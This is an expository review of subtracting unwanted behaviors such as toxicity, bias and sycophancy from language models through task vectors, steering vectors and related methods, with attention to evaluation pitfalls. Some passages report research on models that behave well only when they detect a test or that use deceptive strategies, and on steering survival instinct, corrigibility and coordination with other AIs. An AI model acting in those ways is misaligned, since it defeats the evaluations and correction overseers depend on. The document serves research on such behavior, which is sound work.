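# Subtracting Unwanted Behaviors from Language Models: Weights, Activations, Predictions and Reference Models

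## What does it mean to subtract a behavior from a language model?

A language model can learn behaviors that its developers do not want, such as insulting users or agreeing with whatever they say. Developers usually correct this by training the model further on examples of better behavior. Another family of methods uses subtraction. Researchers obtain two versions of a model's weights, activations or predictions, one with the unwanted behavior and one without it, then take the difference and shift the model in the opposite direction. This is possible because all three are lists of numbers, and one list can be subtracted from another of the same length.

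### The numbers inside a language model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

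Training sets the model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into output, and they stay fixed while the model runs. (Strictly, the trained numbers include "biases" as well as weights; "weights" here covers both.)

Activations, by contrast, change with every input. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes at one layer for one token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running sum that starts with a vector for each token. At every layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then adds the result of its own computation on the updated vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

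The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the textbook example, the logit of "all" is about 0.29 higher than that of "the". Lowering a token's logit by 1 cuts its odds against every other token to about 37% of what they were, so even modest subtractions from logits can change what a model writes.

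Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specialized set of texts, which changes its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and learning an addition to selected weight matrices. Each addition, called an adapter, is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix (about 16.8 million numbers), a rank-16 adapter has only 131,072 numbers to train. Because adapters are separate from the original weights, a researcher can also scale, remove, or subtract them.

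As Jurafsky and Martin note, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as defining a landscape of possible behaviors, and the activations as determining which of them the model produces on a given occasion.

### The shared pattern

Let A be the version with the behavior and B the version without it. The difference A − B is the contrast, and its purpose is to isolate the behavior. Researchers multiply the contrast by a number they choose, the strength, and subtract the result:

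new = old − strength × (A − B)

Suppose some number inside the model is 5 in A and 2 in B, so the contrast is 3. Subtracting the contrast from A at strength 1 gives 2, which only recovers B, a model the researchers already had. It is more interesting to start from B, or from a model much like it. Subtracting at strength 1 then gives −1, a value that neither version had. Researchers do this because "without the behavior" is usually relative. An ordinary model that nobody has trained to be abusive will still produce some abusive text, and the hope is that moving it in the opposite direction to the one from B to A will make it produce less.

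Researchers apply the pattern in four places. With toxicity (roughly, insulting or otherwise abusive text) as the target, the four look like this:

- In the weights, they fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic comments, take the new weights minus the old ones, which gives a "task vector", and subtract that task vector from the original model.
- In the activations, they take the model's mean activation on toxic texts minus its mean activation on civil ones, which gives a "steering vector", and subtract a multiple of it at some layer while the model writes.
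- In the next-token predictions, they train a second model to write toxic text, an "anti-expert", and lower the main model's scores for the tokens that the anti-expert favors.
- In preference training, they give the model pairs of replies, one civil and one toxic, and train it to favor the civil one more than an earlier frozen copy of itself, the "reference model", does.

Preference training fits the pattern most loosely, because the comparison with the reference model is part of the training objective and nothing is subtracted from the finished model. The four methods also differ in how long their effects last. Subtracting from activations or predictions leaves the weights unchanged and works only while the extra computation is running. Subtracting a task vector and preference training both produce new weights.

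### What has to be true for this to work

All of these methods assume that A and B differ only in the behavior, which is rarely quite true. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022), which introduced task vectors, took its toxic text from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites, and used the model before fine-tuning as B. A model fine-tuned on such text learns to insult people, and presumably also learns to write short, informal, opinionated remarks about the news. The difference between A and B includes both, so subtracting it removes some of each.

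A better-matched B reduces the problem. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trains two adapters from an identical starting point, one on a corpus built around a constitution (a written statement of how the model should behave) and one on a control corpus, and takes the difference between them. Whatever both corpora teach should largely cancel. For toxicity, the control would be a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on civil comments from the same news sites. How much cancels depends on how well the two sets of text are matched, and the difference doesn't show which part of it is abuse and which part is comment-section style.

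The contrast also has to mean the same thing on inputs that weren't used to measure it. A steering vector is an average over a set of texts. If those texts were forum arguments, the vector may not work as intended when a user wants dialogue for an abusive character in a novel or asks why a word is offensive. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from LoRA adapters, states this condition mathematically by bounding the error of using one fixed vector for all prompts. The error should be smaller when the adapter's effect on activations varies less from prompt to prompt.

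Using a fixed vector is based on the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that a model encodes a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues think approximately linear structure in enough places is sufficient for steering to be useful. They also warn that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering against one may affect others.

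Subtraction also usually involves extrapolation, because the edited model lies beyond B, while researchers have measured only A, B and perhaps a few points between them. It is unclear what should be there. If one step toward A turns civil text into abusive text, one step the other way might produce unusually considerate text, evasive text or nonsense.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the size of the step matters. They assume that a model's activations on ordinary inputs cluster in a limited region, and that the later layers have learned to handle activations from that region. A small push keeps an activation in or near the region, but a large one moves it beyond what training covered, where the later layers can no longer decode it reliably. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) similarly warns that the correspondence it derives between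 changes in weights and changes in activations is local and may break down when the changes are large.

No theory predicts the right strength for a subtraction, so researchers try several. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, choose it using held-out validation data. This is sensible, but it partly fits the strength to their measure of success, so any weakness in that measure carries over into the edited model.

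### How researchers judge success

Subtracting a behavior from a language model should make that behavior rarer and leave everything else roughly unchanged. Measuring only the behavior is almost useless, because a model that outputs random characters would also avoid insulting users.

To measure toxicity, researchers generally sample many outputs, score each one with a classifier, and report the share above some threshold. They often use RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings designed to draw out toxic continuations. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) follows a widespread convention of sampling 25 continuations per opening, then reporting the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over openings, and the probability that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Neither figure is the share of all continuations that are toxic. If each continuation independently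 had a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be about 40%.

Much of this literature uses the classifier Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score does not correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would find it toxic, and that studies often choose their own threshold without explaining why. They also note that the service scores each text in isolation, so an insult counts the same whether the writer means it or quotes it to object to it. Jigsaw also retrained the underlying model without version numbers, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody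 will be able to rerun the older measurements. Comparisons within one study, made at one time with one classifier, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

To check whether an edit has damaged a model's other abilities, researchers test the model on control tasks, which the edit should not affect, such as general-knowledge questions, arithmetic, or instructions on harmless subjects. Another very common control is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

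Papers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to mix up. Ilharco and colleagues run the edited model on Wikipedia articles to check that it still predicts ordinary prose. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) runs the unmodified model on the edited system's output to check that the output is still fluent. Both checks can miss problems. A model can predict encyclopedia articles well after becoming worse at following instructions, and dull, repetitive output can get an excellent score from the unmodified model.

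Partly for this reason, many newer papers use another language model as a judge, though the judge has blind spots of its own. Xu and colleagues have the judge score each output from 0 to 2 on the target concept, instruction following and fluency, then take the harmonic mean of the three scores. One low score lowers the harmonic mean more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 0, for example, give 0 instead of 1.33. Xu and colleagues also distinguish preference (which way the model leans on the concept) from utility (whether it can still write a coherent, relevant answer), a distinction that is useful beyond their own experiments. When a strong intervention damages utility, the output may no longer show clearly which way the model leans.

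There can also be side effects that none of these measures cover. Examples in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) include "over-refusal", where a model starts to refuse harmless requests, and changes in how well it resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

Any sufficiently large change to a model may disrupt it enough to make a particular behavior rarer. A random control tests for this by repeating the whole procedure with a random direction in place of the contrast. Ilharco and colleagues use a random vector with the same magnitude as the task vector in each layer. If the random vector lowers toxicity as much as the task vector does, the improvement can't be attributed to the contrast. The magnitudes must match, since a much smaller random vector would have little effect simply because of its size.

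### Behavior and disposition

The measures above all describe what a model did on certain prompts under certain settings (its behavior), not what it would do under other conditions (its disposition). Suppose two edited models each give civil replies to 10,000 test prompts, so both have a measured toxicity rate of zero. One has become unlikely to insult anybody in any situation. The other stays civil until a user insults it, which none of the test prompts did.

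Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that, for alignment in general, a model's reply alone does not show what produced it. The same acceptable reply could come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a shortcut tied to signs of a test, a narrow refusal mechanism, or a deceptive strategy. Zare compares this to Aristotle's distinction between the virtuous person and the merely continent one, who also acts well but does so against an inclination to act badly. Subtracting a behavior can have a similar result, called suppression, in which the model no longer shows the behavior but could still easily produce it.

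Finding out requires testing the model under different conditions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends varying them systematically, because good performance on a fixed set of tasks can hide how a model responds to social pressure or an unfamiliar subject. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compares a model's unprompted tendency with its tendency under different levels of incitement. For toxicity, a tester could start with neutral prompts and work up to explicit demands for abuse.

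Zare proposes a more demanding test, in which researchers disturb a model's activations for a sustained period, stop, and observe where its behavior settles. The test needs a comparison model that does equally well on the ordinary evaluation but whose behavior was produced differently, for example by a prompt. If both models recover in the same way, the test doesn't distinguish them. Recovery alone also doesn't show good character, since a bad disposition can be just as stable as a good one.

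A disposition also differs from a capability. A model that helps moderators has to recognize abuse and explain what is wrong with it, and most developers would want to keep that ability while removing the tendency to be abusive. Subtraction does not automatically separate the two, because the difference between toxic and civil text may well include knowledge about insults as well as the inclination to use them.

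Steering a model, or subtracting an anti-expert's predictions from its own, leaves its original weights unchanged, so the original behavior returns in full if someone switches the subtraction off. Preference training and task vector subtraction both change the weights, so neither can be switched off this way. To find out whether the disposition is gone after these methods, researchers have to try to bring the behavior back, for instance with unusual prompts or a small amount of further fine-tuning.

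## Can an unwanted behavior be removed by subtracting weights?

To subtract a behavior from a model's weights, researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of it. The task vector of Ilharco and colleagues is the resulting change in the weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights in one long list, and τ is a list of the same length. Adding τ to the pretrained weights gives back the badly behaved copy. Negation goes the opposite way:

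θ_new = θ − λτ

The number λ is the strength of the negation. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, that weight's entry in τ is 0.03, and negation with λ = 0.5 changes the original 0.50 to 0.485.

The procedure needs only that one round of training. Researchers then build edited models by subtracting at several strengths, test each on held-out data, and keep the strongest edit that stays within their limit on damage to other abilities. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

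### Why arithmetic on weights can work

Subtraction would be meaningless for two arbitrary networks. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks trained separately to keep the same information in the same place. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts with every unit already in its role and changes the weights only slightly. Ilharco and colleagues accordingly did arithmetic only on models that started from the same pretrained weights.

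Song and Zheng also describe linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss on the straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually stays about as low as it is at the two ends. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, which for a language model is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Linear mode connectivity is why averaging such models works, but negation extrapolates to a point outside the segment between them.

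Ilharco and colleagues instead cite earlier findings that, as the weights move from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned copy, performance on the fine-tuning task rises steadily and performance on unrelated tasks hardly changes. Negation would work if both trends continued backward past the pretrained model. Sun and Raskutti (2026) provide some theoretical support for this in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*. They prove that an idealized, very wide transformer responds almost linearly to the weight changes of fine-tuning. How far this holds for real models has to be tested experimentally.

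### Toxicity in GPT-2

The best-known test of negation used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes over the comments in Civil Comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They evaluated each model by generating 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial", chosen to draw out more toxicity, and scoring them with the Detoxify classifier. They tried negation strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and they report the result for the largest strength that kept perplexity on Wikipedia articles within 0.5 points of the original model's.

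| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of matched size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Negation cut the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 in a thousand, far more than chance would explain. The random vector changed nothing, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size. The small rise in perplexity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection rule guaranteed that the rise would be small. The experiment shows how far toxicity could fall within that limit.

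Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting the toxic comments. Loss has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000, and the resulting model's perplexity was vastly higher. Detoxify's scores evidently mean little on the gibberish this model produced, since none of the outputs counted as toxic but their average toxicity score was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the original model.

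The comparison with non-toxic fine-tuning matters more in practice, because a developer would probably try such fine-tuning first. Negation did better on both measures, but it produced 8 toxic texts against 18 for fine-tuning, a difference of only about two standard errors. I would not rely much on that difference without a larger sample.

The effect was also weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, negation lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.3% to 1.8%. In GPT-2 Small, negation lowered it from 3.7% to 2.5% and a random vector lowered it to 3.2%, but the difference between the two results could easily be chance. Negation also reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, although Ilharco and colleagues saw much room for improvement on the most difficult prompts.

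### Image classifiers and the limits of negation

Ilharco and colleagues ran broader tests on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. They made a separate task vector for each of eight target tasks, including reading digits and recognizing traffic signs. They used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as the control, and chose the largest subtraction strength that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on it.

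In ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model tested, negation lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector that lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%. Matching the drop in ImageNet accuracy makes this control more informative than the one for GPT-2.

The average combines very different results. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 50.8% on SUN397, a set of pictures of places, but from 76.4% to 2.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ten digits are about equally common, so answers unrelated to the image would be right about 10% of the time. Because 2.7% is well below that, the model's answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture, in a way that makes the correct answer less likely than chance. On this task, negation left at least some of the relevant information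 in place and changed how the model used it.

Gradient ascent was again destructive, reducing ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. But the comparison was somewhat unfair because only negation had its strength tuned. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues went only part of the way from the original CLIP model to the one produced by gradient ascent, and got better trade-offs than with negation. They report that comparison only for CLIP, so it is unclear which method would do better on toxicity if both were tuned.

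They also found that negation worked better on image tasks where fine-tuning had helped more. The more accuracy the model gained from fine-tuning, the more it lost when they subtracted the task vector. Their explanation is that if a model is already good at a task, the small change from further training doesn't point clearly toward the task, so its opposite doesn't point clearly away. GPT-2 suited the method well because fine-tuning could raise its toxic share from 4.8% to 57%. A model that already flatters users most of the time might have much less room to change. This limits the method because the behaviors developers most want to remove are often ones a model already shows frequently. For such cases, Ilharco and colleagues suggest adding a vector from gradient ascent instead.

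### What else a task vector contains

A vector from toxic comments also captures the style and subjects of comment sections, because fine-tuning trains the copy to predict every token of every comment. In a forty-word abusive comment about a city budget, only two of the words may be abusive.

Unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, has a similar problem. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) divides each text to be forgotten into unwanted words, such as a person's city of birth, and general words. The paper studies a method that trains the model to give these texts a lower probability than the original model does. When the method targeted whole answers, a score for the model's remaining usefulness fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When it targeted only the unwanted words, which ChatGPT picked out, usefulness fell less, but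 still by 74%. The model also became worse at predicting the general words, even though the training no longer targeted them. Adding a term that kept training the model on those words slowed the decline considerably.

These experiments used further training instead of subtracting a task vector, so they are only an analogy for it. They still suggest that marking the toxic words more precisely might not be enough, and that it helps to represent explicitly what the model should keep.

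For task vectors, the matched control from the previous section, a second copy fine-tuned on civil comments, can play that part:

τ_toxic − τ_civil = (θ_toxic − θ_pretrained) − (θ_civil − θ_pretrained) = θ_toxic − θ_civil

The subtraction cancels the pretrained weights and, ideally, the comment-section part that the two vectors share. It leaves the abusive part minus whatever is specific to civil comments.

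Ilharco and colleagues already use differences between task vectors for another purpose, which they call task analogies. In one experiment, they wanted a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive without training on labeled Yelp reviews. They took a task vector for judging Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector from unlabeled Yelp text and one from unlabeled Amazon text. That difference should mostly reflect the change of website. With the smallest T5 model (a Google language model), accuracy was 88.6% after training on labeled Amazon reviews, 89.9% with the analogy, and 91.1% after training on labeled Yelp reviews. With the largest, the figures were 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%. The gains are modest, but the difference between the vectors seems to capture something useful.

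For toxicity, "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, but it treated these as rival methods and did not test subtracting the difference between them. That experiment would take little additional compute. The difference vector would be shorter because the changes shared by both copies cancel, so it may need to be scaled up to have the same effect. Scaling it up would also magnify the random variation from each fine-tuning run, which does not cancel. And if abusive comments are mostly about immigration and civil ones mostly about gardening, the difference will contain immigration as well as abuse.

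### Later tests on stereotypes and harmful advice

Researchers have since tried negation on other behaviors, including untruthfulness and hallucination. In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied it to stereotypes in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B and three of its OPT models. They trained LoRA adapters on 14,872 sentences. About 70% came from Civil Comments and were mostly attacks on people's identity. The rest were stereotyped sentences from the StereoSet dataset.

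CrowS-Pairs measures bias with pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other going against it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so a model with no overall preference scores 0.5. At strength 0.6, LLaMA-2 7B's score fell from 0.667 to 0.588, nearly halfway to 0.5. Perplexity rose only from 8.79 to 8.89 and trivia accuracy fell only from 61.96% to 61.76%, but the common-sense reasoning score fell from 59.2% to 57.1%.

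Larger strengths reduced bias further but did more damage to the model's other abilities. At strength 1, common-sense accuracy fell to 52.4% and trivia accuracy to 57.3%, and the model's response to a prompt about Sikhs drifted off the subject and became incoherent. Dige and colleagues chose 0.6 using the same bias and perplexity curves they report, so performance on new data could be somewhat worse.

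Some of the effect carried over to kinds of bias that StereoSet does not cover. For OPT 1.3B, the CrowS-Pairs score for nationality fell from 0.602 to 0.486, close to the neutral value of 0.5. Dige and colleagues report improvement in every category, but their figures show the disability score rising from 0.723 to 0.754 in OPT 2.7B. They also tested another way of editing weights, which usually harmed the model's other abilities more than negation did, though it reduced bias more in two of the four models. Subtracting a random vector would have been a useful control, since CrowS-Pairs scores can move toward 0.5 simply because a model's predictions distinguish less clearly between the two sentences in a pair.

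Harmful advice was harder to remove. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers to harmful questions, subtracted the task vector, and used GPT-4 to judge the edited models' replies. For LLaMA-2 7B, the share of harmful replies fell from 57% to 35% on the questions used in fine-tuning and from 55% to 39% on new ones. The model's replies to ordinary questions also became much less fluent, with their perplexity rising from 19.8 to 72.2.

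The strength of the subtraction may have caused some of that damage. Liu and colleagues' formula subtracts the entire task vector (λ = 1), whereas Dige and colleagues stopped at 0.6 because perplexity rose faster beyond that point. A smaller strength would probably have preserved more fluency but presumably left even more harmful replies.

Liu and colleagues respond by changing what the badly behaved copy learns. Their method, SKU, trains the copy on the harmful answers as before, and also trains it to answer each harmful question with harmful answers picked at random from other questions. A further loss term pushes the copy's predictions on ordinary questions away from the original model's. Subtracting the resulting task vector cut LLaMA-2 7B's rate of harmful replies to 3%, or 3.5% on new questions, and left the model with a perplexity of 24.9.

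Most of the reduction came from the random answers. Without them, 28.5% of replies were still harmful. Liu and colleagues think the random answers expose the copy to more varied harmful material. That makes sense to me, because a vector for harmful answers in general should be more useful than one for particular answers to particular questions. The other term is harder to understand. Subtraction is supposed to reverse the copy's drift on ordinary questions, but the researchers want to preserve the original model, and reversing a step away from it gives a step away in the opposite direction. Still, removing this term raised perplexity from 24.9 to 30.5.

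Perplexity also makes SKU look better at preserving the model than it was. Liu and colleagues used a measure called BLEURT to compare the edited models' replies to ordinary questions with the original model's. The original scored 0.85, plain negation −1.34, and SKU −1.21. By this measure, SKU changed ordinary replies almost as much as plain negation did, though SKU's replies were more fluent. The results also don't show whether harmful answers would return after a little retraining or under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Liu and colleagues left jailbreaks to future research.

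These later results also don't repeat the pattern in GPT-2, where negation worked better in larger models. Plain negation left 35% of replies harmful in LLaMA-2 7B and 37% in LLaMA-2 13B. Among the OPT models that Dige and colleagues tested, negation reduced bias least in the largest. All of these models date from 2019 to 2023 and have at most 13 billion weights, so they are weak evidence of what negation would do to a current frontier model.

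### What a mathematical guarantee covers

The theoretical case for negation concerns the abilities that it should leave alone. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove an upper limit on how much subtracting the vector for one task, i, can increase the loss on another task, j:

increase in loss on task j ≤ S × C × (3/2 + ε)

C is an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, so it is small when fine-tuning changes the weights little. S is the smoothness of task j's loss, which limits how sharply the loss can curve upward near the model fine-tuned on that task. ε is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the vectors of any two different tasks. It is 0 if the vectors are all orthogonal (at right angles) and 1 if two of them point in the same or opposite directions.

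The proof compares the edited model with the model fine-tuned on task j. The edited model has weights θ_pretrained − λτ_i and the fine-tuned model has weights θ_pretrained + τ_j, so they differ by λτ_i + τ_j. If the strength λ is at most 1, the squared length of this difference is at most C + C + 2εC. Smoothness means that at a distance d from the fine-tuned model, the loss exceeds that model's loss by at most S × d²/2, which is at most S × C × (1 + ε) here. Zeng and colleagues then add S × C/2 for the gap between the fine-tuned model and the pretrained one, which gives the limit above.

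In this theorem, the small size of the update matters more than orthogonality. The limit is proportional to C, while going from completely aligned vectors (ε = 1) to orthogonal ones (ε = 0) only lowers the factor in parentheses from 2.5 to 1.5. Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP's task vectors are mostly close to orthogonal. In two CLIP models that Zeng and colleagues measured, the length of the task vectors was between 0.33% and 0.65% of the length of the pretrained weights.

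The limit is also loose. If the strength is zero, the edit does nothing, yet the proof still allows the loss to increase by S × C. Calculating the limit requires S, which is difficult to measure for a large model. The theorem covers only tasks that have a fine-tuned solution near the pretrained model. It also limits only the average loss, so a serious failure on a few rare inputs could go unnoticed.

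More importantly, the theorem does not show that negation removes the target behavior. Smoothness limits how fast a loss can rise, but proving that the target's loss does rise would require an assumption that guarantees a minimum increase. Convexity along the line through the two models, meaning that the loss curves upward everywhere on it, would be enough. Subtracting the task vector at strength λ would then raise the target's loss by at least λ times the amount by which fine-tuning had lowered it. That bound would fit the finding that negation works best on image tasks where fine-tuning helped most, but Zeng and colleagues do not assume convexity, and real networks need not satisfy it.

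Even that stronger result would be about loss on toxic comments, which is an imperfect measure of toxic behavior. A model can get worse at predicting these comments because it has lost the vocabulary and style of comment sections, and still insult people in a different style.

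## Can an unwanted behavior be removed by subtracting activations?

Subtracting a steering vector from a model's activations only requires running the existing model on texts with and without the behavior, whereas subtracting a behavior from the weights requires first training a copy that shows it. In multiple-choice tests, subtracting a steering vector can substantially reduce a behavior. But it works far better for some behaviors than for others, and even where it works on average, it can make the behavior more likely on some questions.

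### Building and subtracting a steering vector

The best-studied version is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It starts with pairs of texts that differ in a single token. For example, one question about "myopic reward", a preference for small immediate rewards, offers either $10 now or $100 after a week. Researchers append the letter of the impatient answer to one copy of the question and the letter of the patient answer to another. They run the model on both copies and record the activation at the letter in one chosen layer. Because the text before the letter is identical, the difference between the two activations should mostly reflect the choice.

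Averaging over n such pairs gives the steering vector:

v = (1/n) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation with the behavior and h⁻ the activation without it. To subtract the behavior, a program replaces the activation h at the same layer, for each token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h − αv

The later layers then compute the next token from h′ instead of h. The number α sets the strength of the subtraction, and a negative α adds the vector, which should induce the behavior.

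CAA grew out of a simpler method, Activation Addition. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes running the model on one pair of prompts, rescaling the difference in activations, and adding it at one layer. A single pair such as "Love" and "Hate" differs in many ways besides sentiment, and Panickssery and colleagues report that the method did not work consistently across behaviors or prompts. CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, which removes much of the noise. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how many pairs are enough. For most of 36 datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs.

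There is also a mathematical reason to use the average. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other fixed vector brings the h⁻ activations closer, in average squared distance, to their h⁺ partners. Let d = h⁺ − h⁻ for one pair, and let u be any candidate vector. Then:

average of ‖d − u‖² = average of ‖d − v‖² + ‖v − u‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on u, and the second is zero only when u = v. The same argument covers subtraction, because the distance from h⁺ − u to h⁻ is also ‖d − u‖. However, the proof applies only to activations that show the behavior before the subtraction. It doesn't guarantee what happens when v is subtracted from an activation that never showed the behavior, or what the model will write afterward.

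### Fixed subtraction and projection

CAA shifts every activation by the same amount, whether the behavior is strongly present or absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this one of the method's major limitations. Projection avoids it by first measuring how much of the activation lies along v. If v has length 1, that amount is the dot product h·v, and projection removes exactly that much:

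h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose v stands for flattery, and the activation has a component of 3 along v during a flattering reply and 0.5 during a neutral one. The two methods then give:

| Component along v | After subtracting 5v | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

Fixed subtraction pushes the neutral reply further below zero than the flattering one, although the neutral reply needed less correction. Im and Li found a related problem when adding vectors. On test questions where the unsteered model already favored the answer showing the behavior, adding the vector made that answer less likely for all seven behaviors they tested, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. They did not run the matching test for subtraction, on questions where the model already favored the answer without the behavior.

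Projection also has drawbacks. After fixed subtraction, the two components in the example still differ by 2.5, so later layers can use v to distinguish the flattering reply from the neutral one. Projection removes that difference, which could matter if the model has to recognize flattery as well as avoid it. Projection also sets the component to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If ordinary, unflattering replies average 2 along v, projection moves them away from normal too, and it would make more sense to set the component to 2 by adding 2v after the projection.

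Almost all the evidence below concerns fixed vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) are unsure whether the results in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter account of Braun's experiments, extend to methods that use projection.

### Suppressing a behavior and inducing it

Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat in both directions. For each behavior they used 50 new multiple-choice questions and recorded the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behavior. These are the results at strength 1, with no special instructions in the prompt:

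| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Subtraction lowered all seven behaviors, but only by 0.10 on average, while addition raised them by 0.17 on average. Addition had the larger effect on five of the seven. Limited room to fall can't fully explain this, because myopic reward started near the middle of the scale, at 0.49, and subtraction lowered it by only 0.05 while addition raised it by 0.17. Refusal was easier to lower than to raise, perhaps because it started at 0.78. Sycophancy fell slightly whether its vector was added or subtracted, so the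 two operations did not have opposite effects. With 50 questions per behavior, the smallest of these differences may be noise.

Extrapolation may explain the asymmetry. If a chat model's ordinary activations already lie close to the examples without the behavior, only subtraction moves them past the measured range.

Subtracting a vector at greater strength can suppress a behavior more. Im and Li tuned the strength for each behavior, up to 3, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. After they subtracted the mean difference, the average probability of the answer showing the behavior was between 14% and 32% for all seven behaviors they tested. These probabilities were lower than with three other ways of choosing a vector.

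The effect on free text was much smaller. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate open-ended replies from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the behavior. Ratings with the vector added and with it subtracted, both at strength 1, differed by 0.2 points for coordination with other AIs, 0.4 for refusal, and at most 2.7 for any behavior. The lower strength partly explains the contrast with the multiple-choice results. Even so, a large change in the probability of "A" or "B" does not guarantee a visible change in what a model writes. Panickssery and colleagues kept strengths low on open-ended questions because larger ones made the text worse.

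The ease of inducing a trait is also a poor guide to how much of it there is to remove. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100, without steering and with the trait's vector added at strengths up to 2.5. They call a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. A trait is "intractable" if its score started low and barely changed, or if they could not obtain a usable vector.

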